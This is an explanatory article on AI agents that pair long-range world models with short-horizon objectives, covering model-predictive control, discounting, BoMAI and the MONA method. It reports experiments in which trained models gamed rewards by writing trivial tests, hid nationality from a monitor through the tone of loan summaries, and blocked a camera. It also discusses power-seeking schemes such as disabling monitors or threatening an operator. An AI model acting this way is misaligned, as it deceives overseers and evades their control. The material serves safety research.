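# Agents with a Long-Horizon World Model and a Short-Horizon Objective: How to Build Them and Check That the Separation Holds

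## The parts of such an agent and its three horizons

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a robot arm, or the controller of a chemical plant. Some agents have one part that predicts the results of an action, another that scores those results, and a search procedure that looks for the actions with the best score. Because prediction and scoring are separate, they can cover different lengths of time. A builder could in principle combine a predictor that stays accurate for years with a score that counts only the coming week. The resulting agent would predict long-run consequences but would not choose its actions for the sake of them.

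This sketch omits details that determine whether a real machine would behave like that, starting with what each part does and how far into the future it extends.

### Four parts and a loop

The *world model* takes a description of the present situation and an action, and predicts the situation one step later. It can predict further ahead by using each prediction as its next input. In recent agents the model is a neural network that learns from data, and it usually predicts a compressed internal description, the *latent state*, which leaves out most of the detail of a camera image. The *cost*, or objective, gives each predicted state a number, low for good states and high for bad ones. Reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, mostly uses the same function with the opposite sign, called *reward*. The *planner* searches over sequences of actions, using the world model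 to predict their results and the cost to score them. A *policy* maps a situation directly to an action, without search.

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) describe an agent that has all of these parts, which they tested on 104 simulated control tasks such as walking and picking up objects. An encoder turns each observation into a latent state. Other networks predict the next latent state, the reward for an action, and the total reward still to come. The planner draws action sequences from a bell curve, runs each one through the world model, moves the curve towards the sequences that scored well, and draws again. The policy proposes some of the candidate sequences, so the search starts with some informed guesses. Although these parts compute different things, Hansen and colleagues train the encoder, the world model, the reward predictor and the predictor of later reward together, on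 a single loss.

*Model-predictive control* (MPC) is the loop in which such parts usually run. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, calls the planning step of the architecture he proposes for general AI identical to it. An ordinary truck on a simulated motorway is enough to show the steps, and Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, supply one:

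1. *Observe.* The controller reads the truck's position, lane and speed, and takes noisy measurements of the vehicles around it.
2. *Predict.* It extrapolates each neighbour a few steps ahead, on the assumption that the neighbour keeps its lane and its acceleration, and works out where the truck itself would be under each available combination of acceleration and lane change.
3. *Score.* It adds up the cost of the states and actions along each path. A path must also keep a safe distance from the neighbours, and the required distance grows with every step ahead, because the uncertainty about their positions grows too.
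4. *Choose.* It finds the cheapest permitted sequence by dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the last step to the first.
5. *Carry out the first action.* Only the first acceleration and lane command go to the truck.
6. *Repeat.* The controller measures again and solves the whole problem afresh.

An agent may plan several actions but execute only the first before replanning, because its predictions can be wrong. A neighbouring car may brake, or the first measurement may have been off, and a plan made from the new observation corrects for this without any special machinery. The agent can still use the rest of the old plan. TD-MPC2, for example, shifts it forward by one step and starts the next search from it. Some agents execute more than one action before they observe again. The agent in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) may execute any number of its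 planned actions, up to all of them, before replanning.

The period the planner examines therefore moves forward as the agent acts. An event with a fixed date that is too far off to matter today will eventually fall within that period, but possibly too late for the agent to deal with it.

### Where the loop came from

MPC is older than its use with neural networks. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces the idea to a moving-horizon controller that Propoi described in 1963 and to a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, which already sets out the routine of measuring, computing a plan, using its first portion and measuring again. Richalet and colleagues first described industrial applications in 1976, when Shell had already been running its own method for some years. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) publishes the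 1969 thesis proposal and later correspondence of that method's inventor, Charles Cutler. Cutler managed the catalytic cracking department at Shell's New Orleans refinery when a strike in 1973 kept him locked in the plant for three or four months. He had no one to ask for permission, so he wrote the program and tried it. According to Skogestad and Adams, most of the world's larger refineries still use the method extensively.

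Badgwell and Qin note in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* that MPC has found its greatest acceptance in refining and chemical plants. The reason is economic. The most profitable way to run a cracking unit or a distillation column is often at several limits, such as a maximum temperature and a fully open valve. If the temperature fluctuates, operators must keep it well below the limit, but a controller that predicts how the temperature will respond lets them narrow that margin. In one early application, the controller adjusted product flows to steady the temperatures in a distillation column, and the extra light product was worth $150,000 a year. In a typical plant, Qin and Badgwell write, simple feedback loops below the MPC layer act every second, the MPC layer acts every minute, and optimizers above it revise its targets hourly or daily. A refinery controller can therefore use a short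 horizon, because the layers above it account for longer-range economics when they set its targets.

### How far each part reaches

The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead the world model's predictions remain accurate enough to use. The *planning horizon*, written H, is the number of steps the planner searches before it acts. The literature does not use these names consistently. Qin and Badgwell, like most control engineers, call the interval over which the controller plans the "prediction horizon". *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, and *POMRL* (2022) tie the length of planning to the discount factor, which weights later rewards and is separate from the number of steps searched.

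*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) separates the effects of prediction and planning in an experiment with a simulated robot arm. The planner searched five steps ahead for the actions that would bring the scene closest to a target, and the experimenters varied how far away the target was. To rule out bad predictions as a cause of failure, they replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts every outcome exactly. Success still fell from 92% with the target five steps away to 41% with the target twenty steps away. Perfect prediction did not prevent this drop because the planner used only the first five steps of predictions, and over five steps a good move can look no better than a poor one. For example, getting the gripper into position for a grasp may at first take it further from the target. With the learned world model,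 success at twenty steps was about the same, at 40%, although the model's predictions were good enough to rank an expert's actions reliably thirty steps ahead when the search extended that far.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a planner searches too far ahead with its world model. *HaM-World* (2026) varies the planning horizon H without retraining the world model. The best H was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the return on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting. Accumulating prediction error is the natural explanation, though longer action sequences are also harder to search well. Planners of this kind therefore keep H small, and TD-MPC2's official configuration searches three steps.

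The *objective horizon* is the span of time whose outcomes affect the agent's choice, through any mechanism. Neither of the two spans above determines it. If the planner only adds up predicted costs over H steps, the objective horizon equals H. Two common additions make it differ from H, one by giving later steps less weight and the other by including steps that the search never visits.

The first is the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Rewards on successive steps therefore have the weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on. The agent is short-sighted when γ is close to 0, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and gives later rewards strong weight when γ is close to 1. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when the task never ends. In that case the weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the *effective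 horizon*. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) interprets 1−γ as the chance that the process ends at each step, as when a robot breaks down. The effective horizon is then the average number of steps before the end.

An effective horizon is a rough length, and rewards beyond it still carry weight. With γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. For the same γ and a fraction of 1%, that is 459 steps. The paper separately treats finite-horizon agents, which give no weight to anything after a fixed step. The word *myopic* properly applies to finite-horizon agents whose objective ends after one step or a short fixed span.

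Raising γ alone can reverse an agent's choice, and raising it further can reverse the choice back. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is 0 at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and returns to 0 at γ = 1. A very short-sighted agent gives the gain almost no weight, and a very far-sighted one gives the loss almost as much weight as the gain, so the branch appeals only to agents in between.

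The other addition is the *terminal value*, an estimate of all the reward or cost that comes after the search ends. For H = 3 the score of a plan becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₄),

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the predicted rewards of the three planned actions, s₄ is the state in which they would leave the world, and V(s₄) is the terminal value of that state. Hansen and colleagues point out that a plan chosen without the last term is only locally optimal in time, and that with it the score estimates the return over the whole future. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) likewise describes controllers with such a term as reasoning, in effect, over an infinite horizon.

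If V were exact, the length of the search would not matter. The best total from today is the best combination of today's reward and the best total from tomorrow, and expanding that relation over more days does not change the answer. Hamze and colleagues state the result for their truck: with the exact value at the end, any search of one step or more gives the same policy as planning forever, provided that the discounting matches throughout and no constraints apply beyond the window. Exact values are out of reach for a truck in traffic, so they train a network to approximate them. A separate theory covers how much error such an approximation may contain. In their simulated traffic, the combination of search and learned terminal cost had no collisions and the lowest cost of any configuration they compared, including a search with the terminal cost set to zero. Learning V from data also connects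 MPC to reinforcement learning, a connection that *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops at length.

### A machine that needs servicing

In a small example, an agent runs a machine for five days. The machine earns 10 each day it runs and 0 on a day when the agent services it. Unless the agent services it on day 1 or day 2, the machine breaks down at the end of day 5, which costs 40. The world model predicts all of this correctly from the start, so the prediction horizon is five days in every version. The agent earns 50 − 40 = 10 in total if it never services the machine, and 40 if it services it once, on day 1 or day 2.

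| Design | Planning horizon | Objective horizon | Service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal value | 3 days | 3 days | never | 10 |
| No terminal value | 4 days | 4 days | day 2 | 40 |
| No terminal value, γ = 0.5 | 4 days | about 2 days (effective) | never | 10 |
| Terminal value of −40 for an unserviced machine | 3 days | through day 5 | day 1 or 2 | 40 |

With H = 3, no terminal value and no discounting, the planner on day 1 examines days 1 to 3. Running the machine throughout earns 30 and any service would reduce that by 10, so the machine runs. On day 2 the planner examines days 2 to 4, and the totals are the same. On day 3 the window includes the breakdown, but a service can no longer prevent it. Running to the end now scores 30 − 40 = −10, and a service would lower that to −20. The agent therefore keeps running the machine until it breaks down, even though its world model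 could have predicted the breakdown on day 1.

Extending the search by one day, to H = 4, changes the outcome. The agent still runs the machine on day 1, since days 1 to 4 contain no breakdown. On day 2 the window includes the breakdown on day 5. Running throughout now scores 40 − 40 = 0 and servicing at once scores 30, so the agent services the machine and finishes with a total of 40. The search only had to span the four days from the last day on which a service helps to the breakdown, rather than all five days from the start.

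With the four-day search and γ set to 0.5, the agent still keeps running the machine, as it did with the three-day search. On day 2 a service gives up 10 immediately and saves 40 three days later, but the discounted saving is only 40 × 0.125 = 5. The planner has examined the breakdown but given it too little weight, and a service would be worthwhile only with γ above about 0.63. This agent would service the machine if the breakdown cost more than 80. The agent with H = 3 and no terminal value would keep running it even if the breakdown cost a million, because day 5 does not enter its score on the days when a service could help.

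The last case returns to H = 3 without discounting and adds a terminal value of −40 whenever the window ends before day 5 and the machine has missed its service. On day 1, running for three days scores 30 − 40 = −10. Servicing on day 1 or day 2 scores 20, and either choice leads to a total of 40. The −40 leaves out the 20 that the machine would earn on days 4 and 5, but this doesn't affect the comparison because the machine would earn it in either case. With exact values, even a one-day search would be enough. On day 2, running earns 10 and leaves a machine worth 30 − 40 = −10, for a total of 0, while servicing earns nothing and leaves a machine worth 30.

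Suppose the agent with the terminal value ran the machine on day 1 and services it on day 2. No plan it has examined by then extends to day 5, yet it services the machine to avoid the breakdown on day 5. Its search is exactly as short as that of the agent that let the machine break, but its objective extends to the end. Setting H = 3 in the configuration file therefore does not prevent events beyond three days from influencing this agent.

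## Deciding what the objective may count, and why one would bound it

In the maintenance example, a short search with no terminal value let a machine break down even though the world model could predict the breakdown. Some safety researchers think such losses may be worth accepting, because an agent that gives the distant future no weight also has less reason to prepare for it in ways its operators would not want.

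### Schemes that cost now and pay later

Money, computing power and freedom from supervision help with almost any goal. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) summarizes Omohundro's 2008 thesis that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, meaning a position from which it can more easily achieve arbitrary goals.

Gaining power usually takes an investment. An agent that copies itself to other machines or switches off a monitor spends time and effort at once and benefits afterwards. The safety argument for a bounded objective rests on this gap, and it has three premises:

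1. *Delay.* A scheme of this kind lowers the agent's score at first, and its benefits arrive only later.
2. *Cut-off.* The objective ends before the benefits arrive, and no term in it stands for what happens afterwards.
3. *Control.* The agent chooses whichever available behaviour scores best on this objective.

The agent therefore does not start the scheme, since the same behaviour without it scores better. Even if the agent correctly predicts with its world model that the scheme would succeed, its objective gives it no reason to begin. Without the scheme's initial loss of score, though, the two behaviours would score the same, and the agent might start the scheme by chance.

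The objective must also give zero weight to reward after the cut-off, which discounting does not do. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up 1 unit of reward now to switch off a monitor if doing so gained it more than about 8.2 units twenty steps later, and control over its own reward could gain it far more than that.

### Power-seeking and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical account of when power pays. They take a finite environment with known rules, consider many possible reward functions for it, and ask which actions are optimal for most of them. They define the power of a state s as

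POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V\* is the best discounted total that an agent can obtain from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over the reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the part the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the rest into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent could do well from there under many different goals.

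Their example is a fork. From a state on the left branch, the agent can stay where it is or alternate between that state and a neighbour. From a state on the right branch, it has the same options and can also move to the neighbour and stay there. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the right-hand state has power 2/3 at every γ. The left-hand state has power (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which is also 2/3 at γ = 0 but falls to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1. The extra option on the right is worth nothing to an agent that looks one step ahead, and it becomes more valuable as the agent looks further ahead.

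The choice at the fork follows the same pattern. At γ = 0 only the reward of the next state counts, so if rewards follow the same distribution in every state, left and right are equally likely to be optimal. Overall, more reward functions favour going right. Turner and colleagues prove their results about steering towards larger sets of possible end states for agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so a strict difference in power at γ = 1 also holds for γ close to 1.

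These results support the cut-off premise in the extreme case, but they do not show that short-sighted agents avoid power altogether. A dead end has power 1/2 at every γ. Even at γ = 0, either branch has more, because an agent that can choose among several next states can expect a better immediate reward than an agent with only one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedier policies may accumulate short-term power, while policies that are optimal for γ near 1 may accumulate long-term power. All of this concerns optimal policies and averages over reward functions. Turner and colleagues leave the extension to trained systems for later work.

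### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent whose surroundings are meant to make the delay and cut-off premises true. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has m steps, numbered from 0, and at step j the agent maximizes the expected value of

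rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁,

the rewards that remain in the current episode. The window of a model-predictive controller moves forward with every step, but this one has a fixed end, so the agent counts fewer and fewer rewards as the episode goes on.

An episode boundary alone would not be enough. An agent with an internet connection might persuade someone to alter its rewards before the episode ended, so outside power could still increase its reward. The box is meant to prevent this. No information leaves the room while the door is closed. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and each remaining step gets a reward of 0. The agent has therefore received every reward it counts by the time the operator can act on anything it wrote, so power in the outside world is useless to it, even if it can see how to get some.

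The world model has no such limit. BoMAI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans with the most probable one. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind to infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, more often when the agent expects to learn much from this. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it consults the mentor less and less.

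They also identify a gap in their own design. The rewards of a finished episode are stored in computer memory, which can change. The agent might model its reward as the number the memory ends up holding, when the designers meant the number the operator typed. Both models fit the agent's experience equally well as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. An agent with the first model would have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the memory. The cut-off premise would then fail in the world model the agent plans with, even though it holds for the objective as the designers wrote it.

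Their remedy is to give world models a lower initial probability the more memory they need during an episode. A model may use only ℓ cells of working memory during an episode but unlimited memory between episodes, and its initial probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A model in which the outside world does not change until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that tracks how outside events feed back into the reward. Under that assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually settles on models in which the outside effects of its current actions cannot change its current reward, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

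The proof describes an agent with unlimited experience, and the paper has only informal arguments for the period before that. BoMAI also cannot be run, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The proof assumes that modelling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modelling the room alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, made a first check of this assumption using the better-performing neural-network agents on a public leaderboard. The widest layer in each network ranged from 8 units for a pendulum with 3 state variables to 1,600 for a simulated walker with 24, so larger environments tend to need larger networks. They found no data on the specific comparison the proof needs, between modelling the room alone and modelling it together with the outside world.

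### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply a bounded objective to language models of the kind that companies already train. Their paper, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), addresses *reward hacking*, where a system gets high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. In a multi-step hack, an early action sets up a later one, so the hack fits the pattern of an early sacrifice for a later gain.

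Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximize the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the episode. MONA trains it to maximize only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The sum excludes later rewards, so training never reinforces an action because of something it made possible two steps later.

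Approval takes the place of the terminal value in a one-step search. A critic learns that value from the rewards that followed earlier actions, whereas the overseer judges an action without seeing what it leads to. Under MONA, the distant future still affects the agent's choices, but only through the overseer's predictions of it. The paper shows that the agent is optimal for the whole task if approval equals the value of the best possible policy, and that it gets at least as much reward as an expert if approval equals the value of the expert's policy.

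Farquhar and colleagues also prove what the agent has an incentive to control. They draw a causal diagram of the agent's situation and look for paths from the present action to something the objective counts. Under ordinary training these paths run through every later state and reward, while under MONA they run only through the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent may therefore still have a reason to mislead the person who approves, but it has no reason to prepare a hack that would raise later approvals.

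They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards and changing only how far training carried them back.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. A second model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on independent tests. Over ten training runs for each method, MONA produced a lower measured reward and a higher score on the independent tests. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which makes the setting less natural.

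In the second setting, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Both the ordinarily trained model and the MONA model learned to avoid the monitor, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 1. Yet the ordinary model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, its summary described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's, and it decided accordingly. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. The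 MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality. That was lower than the ordinary model's score, but here the designers wanted the loss in performance.

The third was a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can collect the reward twice. The approval came from the value of a policy that does the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended, but with long horizons it learned to block the camera. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, short-horizon agents did worse and needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with heavy noise, the experimenters could find an intermediate horizon that gave good performance without the hack.

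A fourth setting was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no hack for the shorter horizon to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

These results all come from the team that proposed the method. The code for the grid experiments is public, but the language-model experiments used a training procedure with proprietary details, so outsiders can reproduce them only approximately. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems. They expect it to reduce performance wherever a good strategy would surprise the overseer, as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised expert players. They also consider close monitoring sufficient while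 reward hacks remain detectable and easy to fix.

### Early payoffs and long steps

The delay premise fails for any harmful act that is rewarded within the window. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test input and prints the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this hack, because it takes only a single step. Nor does it prevent a chatbot from winning approval by telling people what they want to hear.

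BoMAI faces a version of this problem too. It could threaten the operator with damage in the outside world unless he gives it high reward at once, and it would have no incentive to disable the threat because it is indifferent to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. That seems right for a threat the operator recognizes, but the protection then depends on his judgement rather than on the bounded objective.

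Farquhar and colleagues answer the general objection on practical grounds. They argue that an overseer can usually detect a single-step hack more easily than one spread over many steps, and that other methods can deal with what remains. This is less reassuring the more an agent can do in one step. They define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment, so it could be one line of conversation or a program that runs for months. A one-step horizon may therefore include an entire scheme, both what the agent gives up and what it gains, in which case the cut-off premise fails. They advise designers to keep each step well below the size at which it could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. They concede that this limit might be severe for a system much more capable than people, and nobody knows where it lies.

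Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the full episode. An agent with *M-step myopia* optimizes the rewards of the next M steps plus an approval at the end. Later rewards have no direct weight. A larger M usually brings better performance and more opportunity for hacking, but not always. In one small example from the MONA paper, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 in total and one with a two-step horizon earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

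A window that moves forward can also let an agent complete a long scheme it never planned. The first step may score well for an unrelated reason, so the agent takes it. Later the scheme's payoff comes within the window, and the agent then has an ordinary short-term reason to finish. Farquhar and colleagues give this as one reason they cannot prove that myopic optimization excludes long hacks. They consider it much less dangerous than deliberate search for such hacks, since hacks that work in the real world are hard to find by accident.

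### Approval as a way back for long-run aims

Approval is useful because it contains a forecast of the long run, and for the same reason it weakens the cut-off premise. Richard Ngo pressed this point in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), an essay that Farquhar and colleagues cite. Suppose an overseer's approval M(s, a) ranks actions correctly by their long-run worth. One can then define an ordinary reward

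r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In a predictable environment, a far-sighted agent that maximizes this reward prefers exactly the actions that the overseer approves. Any long-run goal that a reward can express, approval can express too. An overseer who approves whatever leads to more berries will train an agent to acquire whatever helps in gathering berries, just as a reward for each berry would.

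Defenders of myopic training accept the equation but dispute what follows from it. Real feedback contains mistakes, and they expect mistakes in approval to do less damage than mistakes in reward. A slightly wrong reward can make an extreme strategy optimal, and the agent can learn that strategy without anyone endorsing it. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. A person judging its moves one by one would not have approved of the circling. By the same reasoning, an overseer who wants berries would object if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get them.

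Ngo answers that when the agent is supposed to find strategies nobody knows yet, the overseer can judge a move only by predicting its results and rating them, which brings back the problems of rewarding results. The defenders suggest giving the overseer help, for example from a second AI that argues against the first, so that the overseer is always stronger than the agent being trained. The MONA experiments do not settle this disagreement, because their language-model tasks had only two steps and the approval came from simple automatic ratings.

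They do bear out another of Ngo's warnings. An overseer that waits to see how a sequence of actions turns out will approve every action in it if the final state wrongly looks excellent. Training then strengthens the whole scheme, as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this in the loan task by letting a frozen model finish each episode and using the result as approval for the first step. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone, so the hidden discrimination returned even though training still optimized a single step.

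A builder therefore has to decide how far approval may depend on results. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. They expect it will often be better to let the overseer predict how useful an action is, assuming the agent carries on, but without observing what the agent does next. Basing approval on simulated results is riskier, and an overseer who plays out the real episode and rewards its outcome is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. The safer options give the overseer less information. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait to reward it until a reply shows whether the email was any good, but a MONA overseer has to judge the email when it is sent.

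Ngo also questions the control premise in his essay, arguing that short-sighted training need not produce a short-sighted system. His critics largely agree. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training on short episodes can encourage goals that extend beyond the episode if the training is meant to induce long-term optimization. Approving far-sighted steps might have this effect. Farquhar and colleagues likewise claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides, and a model may have picked up other aims elsewhere in its training. Control is easier to establish for a planner that ranks plans by a cost function its designer wrote, because anyone can read that function in the code. It becomes harder again once the agent learns the cost function or a trained policy replaces the planner.

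### Delayed harm that the agent predicts

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only actions that lower the objective now and raise it later. Much ordinary damage comes from actions that score well now and do harm later. Suppose an irrigation controller's objective is the value of the water it delivers this season, minus the cost of pumping. Its world model correctly predicts that pumping at full rate will dry out the wells in ten years. Full-rate pumping scores best this season and in each season after it, so the controller pumps until the wells fail, without scheming or concealment. The objective's cut-off removes the incentive to protect the distant future as well as the incentive to prepare for it.

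BoMAI would behave similarly, because it earns reward for answers that convince the operator, and its score doesn't depend on what happens when he acts on them outside the box. Cohen and colleagues regard wrong answers as tolerable because people can discover the fault, learn from it and return with better questions. Learning from mistakes works only if people notice the damage while they can still repair it. Cohen and colleagues also propose placing two agents in the box to argue opposite sides before the operator decides.

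A designer who expects a particular harm can add a term for it to the objective. For example, the irrigation controller's objective could include a penalty for any fall in the water table during the season. Such a term is a hand-made substitute for a terminal value, and it covers only the harms the designer thought of. It also gives the controller an incentive to influence the gauge that measures the water table. Approval has a similar limit, since only an overseer who understands wells will object to the pumping.

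The long-range world model can help here if we use its predictions to veto plans. The controller would still rank plans by this season's results, but a separate check would simulate the best plan ten years ahead and reject it if the wells ran dry. Because the check never raises a plan's score for a better distant future, it does not make long-term investments in power worthwhile. But the controller's behaviour would then depend on events ten years away, so the objective horizon would no longer be one season. A planner searching for the best plan that passes the check will also tend to find plans whose damage the world model fails to predict, so the check is only as reliable as the model's ten-year predictions.

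## Training the world model on prediction alone

A world model used to check plans for long-run damage should predict bad outcomes as accurately as good ones. If the model is also trained on the agent's score, it may learn mainly what affects the score. Builders can avoid this by training the model only on prediction.

In *reward-free training*, the model learns from recordings of an agent's observations and actions, with no labels marking outcomes as good or bad. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) describes the goal as using fixed sequences of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) to build an agent that can do many tasks in the same environment. The objective is introduced only when planning starts, so a builder can change it without retraining the model. TD-MPC2, by contrast, trains its world model on reward and value as well as on prediction.

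### Pixels or latent states

The next camera image in the recording serves as the right answer for each prediction. A model can try to predict that image pixel by pixel, but much of an image is unpredictable and irrelevant to control. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. Each misplaced blade adds to the loss, so training uses the model's capacity to predict where the blades are. If a leaf is equally likely to swing left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is a blur of the two.

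The *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts latent states instead. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small one called LeWM, with about 15 million parameters. Its encoder turns the image oₜ into a latent state zₜ, a list of 192 numbers. Its predictor takes zₜ and the action aₜ and outputs a prediction ẑₜ₊₁ of the next latent state. The encoder also processes the image that actually came next, and the loss is the squared distance between the two results:

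‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

Training adjusts both networks to reduce this loss, so the encoder learns to describe a scene in terms the predictor can forecast, and it can leave out the grass.

When Maes and colleagues added a second loss that required the latent state to reproduce the whole image, the success rate on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, fell from 96% to 86%. The size of the drop is uncertain because results varied by several points between training runs, but the extra visual detail did not help.

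### Collapse and the regularizer

The prediction loss can fall without the predictions improving, a flaw that pixel prediction avoids. For example, if the encoder divides every latent state by ten and the predictor adjusts to match, every squared error falls to a hundredth of its former size. Training can keep lowering the loss in this way until the encoder gives every image the same latent state and the loss is zero. After this *representation collapse*, the model is useless for planning because every predicted state is the same as the goal state.

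Some builders prevent collapse by using a frozen, pretrained encoder. In V-JEPA 2's video training, the targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and no gradient passes through that copy. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that such training does not in general minimize any well-defined objective. PLDM, the model from *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, uses a loss with seven terms, and their weights take a lot of work to tune.

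LeWM needs only one extra term, a regularizer called SIGReg that *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced. It pushes the latent states in a training batch to spread out like an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that is equally wide in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg tests it along one line at a time:

1. It draws random directions, 1,024 of them in LeWM, and projects the latent states onto each. Every direction yields a list of single numbers h₁, …, h_N.
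2. It compares each list with the standard bell curve by computing T = ∫ w(t) |(1/N) Σₙ exp(ithₙ) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt, where w(t) is a weighting function.
3. It averages T over the directions. The full training loss is then ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z), where Z is the batch of latent states and λ sets the strength of the regularizer.

The average of exp(ithₙ) is the list's characteristic function, which completely determines a distribution. If all the latent states coincide, this average has size 1 at every t, while exp(−t²/2) falls towards 0, so T is large. T is also large for projections onto any direction in which the states barely vary. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the states' projections onto every line match the bell curve, the states must follow the Gaussian distribution.

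*LeJEPA* claims on this basis to eliminate collapse by design. In practice, the regularizer competes with the other loss. Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that image encoders trained this way do not reach the Gaussian target, which they also consider too strict. A planner needs only enough spread to tell states apart, and LeWM seems to achieve this with little tuning. Its success rate on Push-T stayed above 80% for λ between 0.01 and 0.2 and dropped sharply only at 0.5, where the regularizer outweighed prediction.

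Zu, Przystupa and colleagues (2026) show in *Σ-LeWM* that, if prediction errors follow a bell curve, the first term reduces uncertainty about the next latent state given the present state and action. The second term, SIGReg, keeps uncertainty about the next state high when the present state and action are unknown. The difference between these two uncertainties is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the present state and action reveal about the next state, regardless of whether that state is desirable.

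### Adding a planner and a goal

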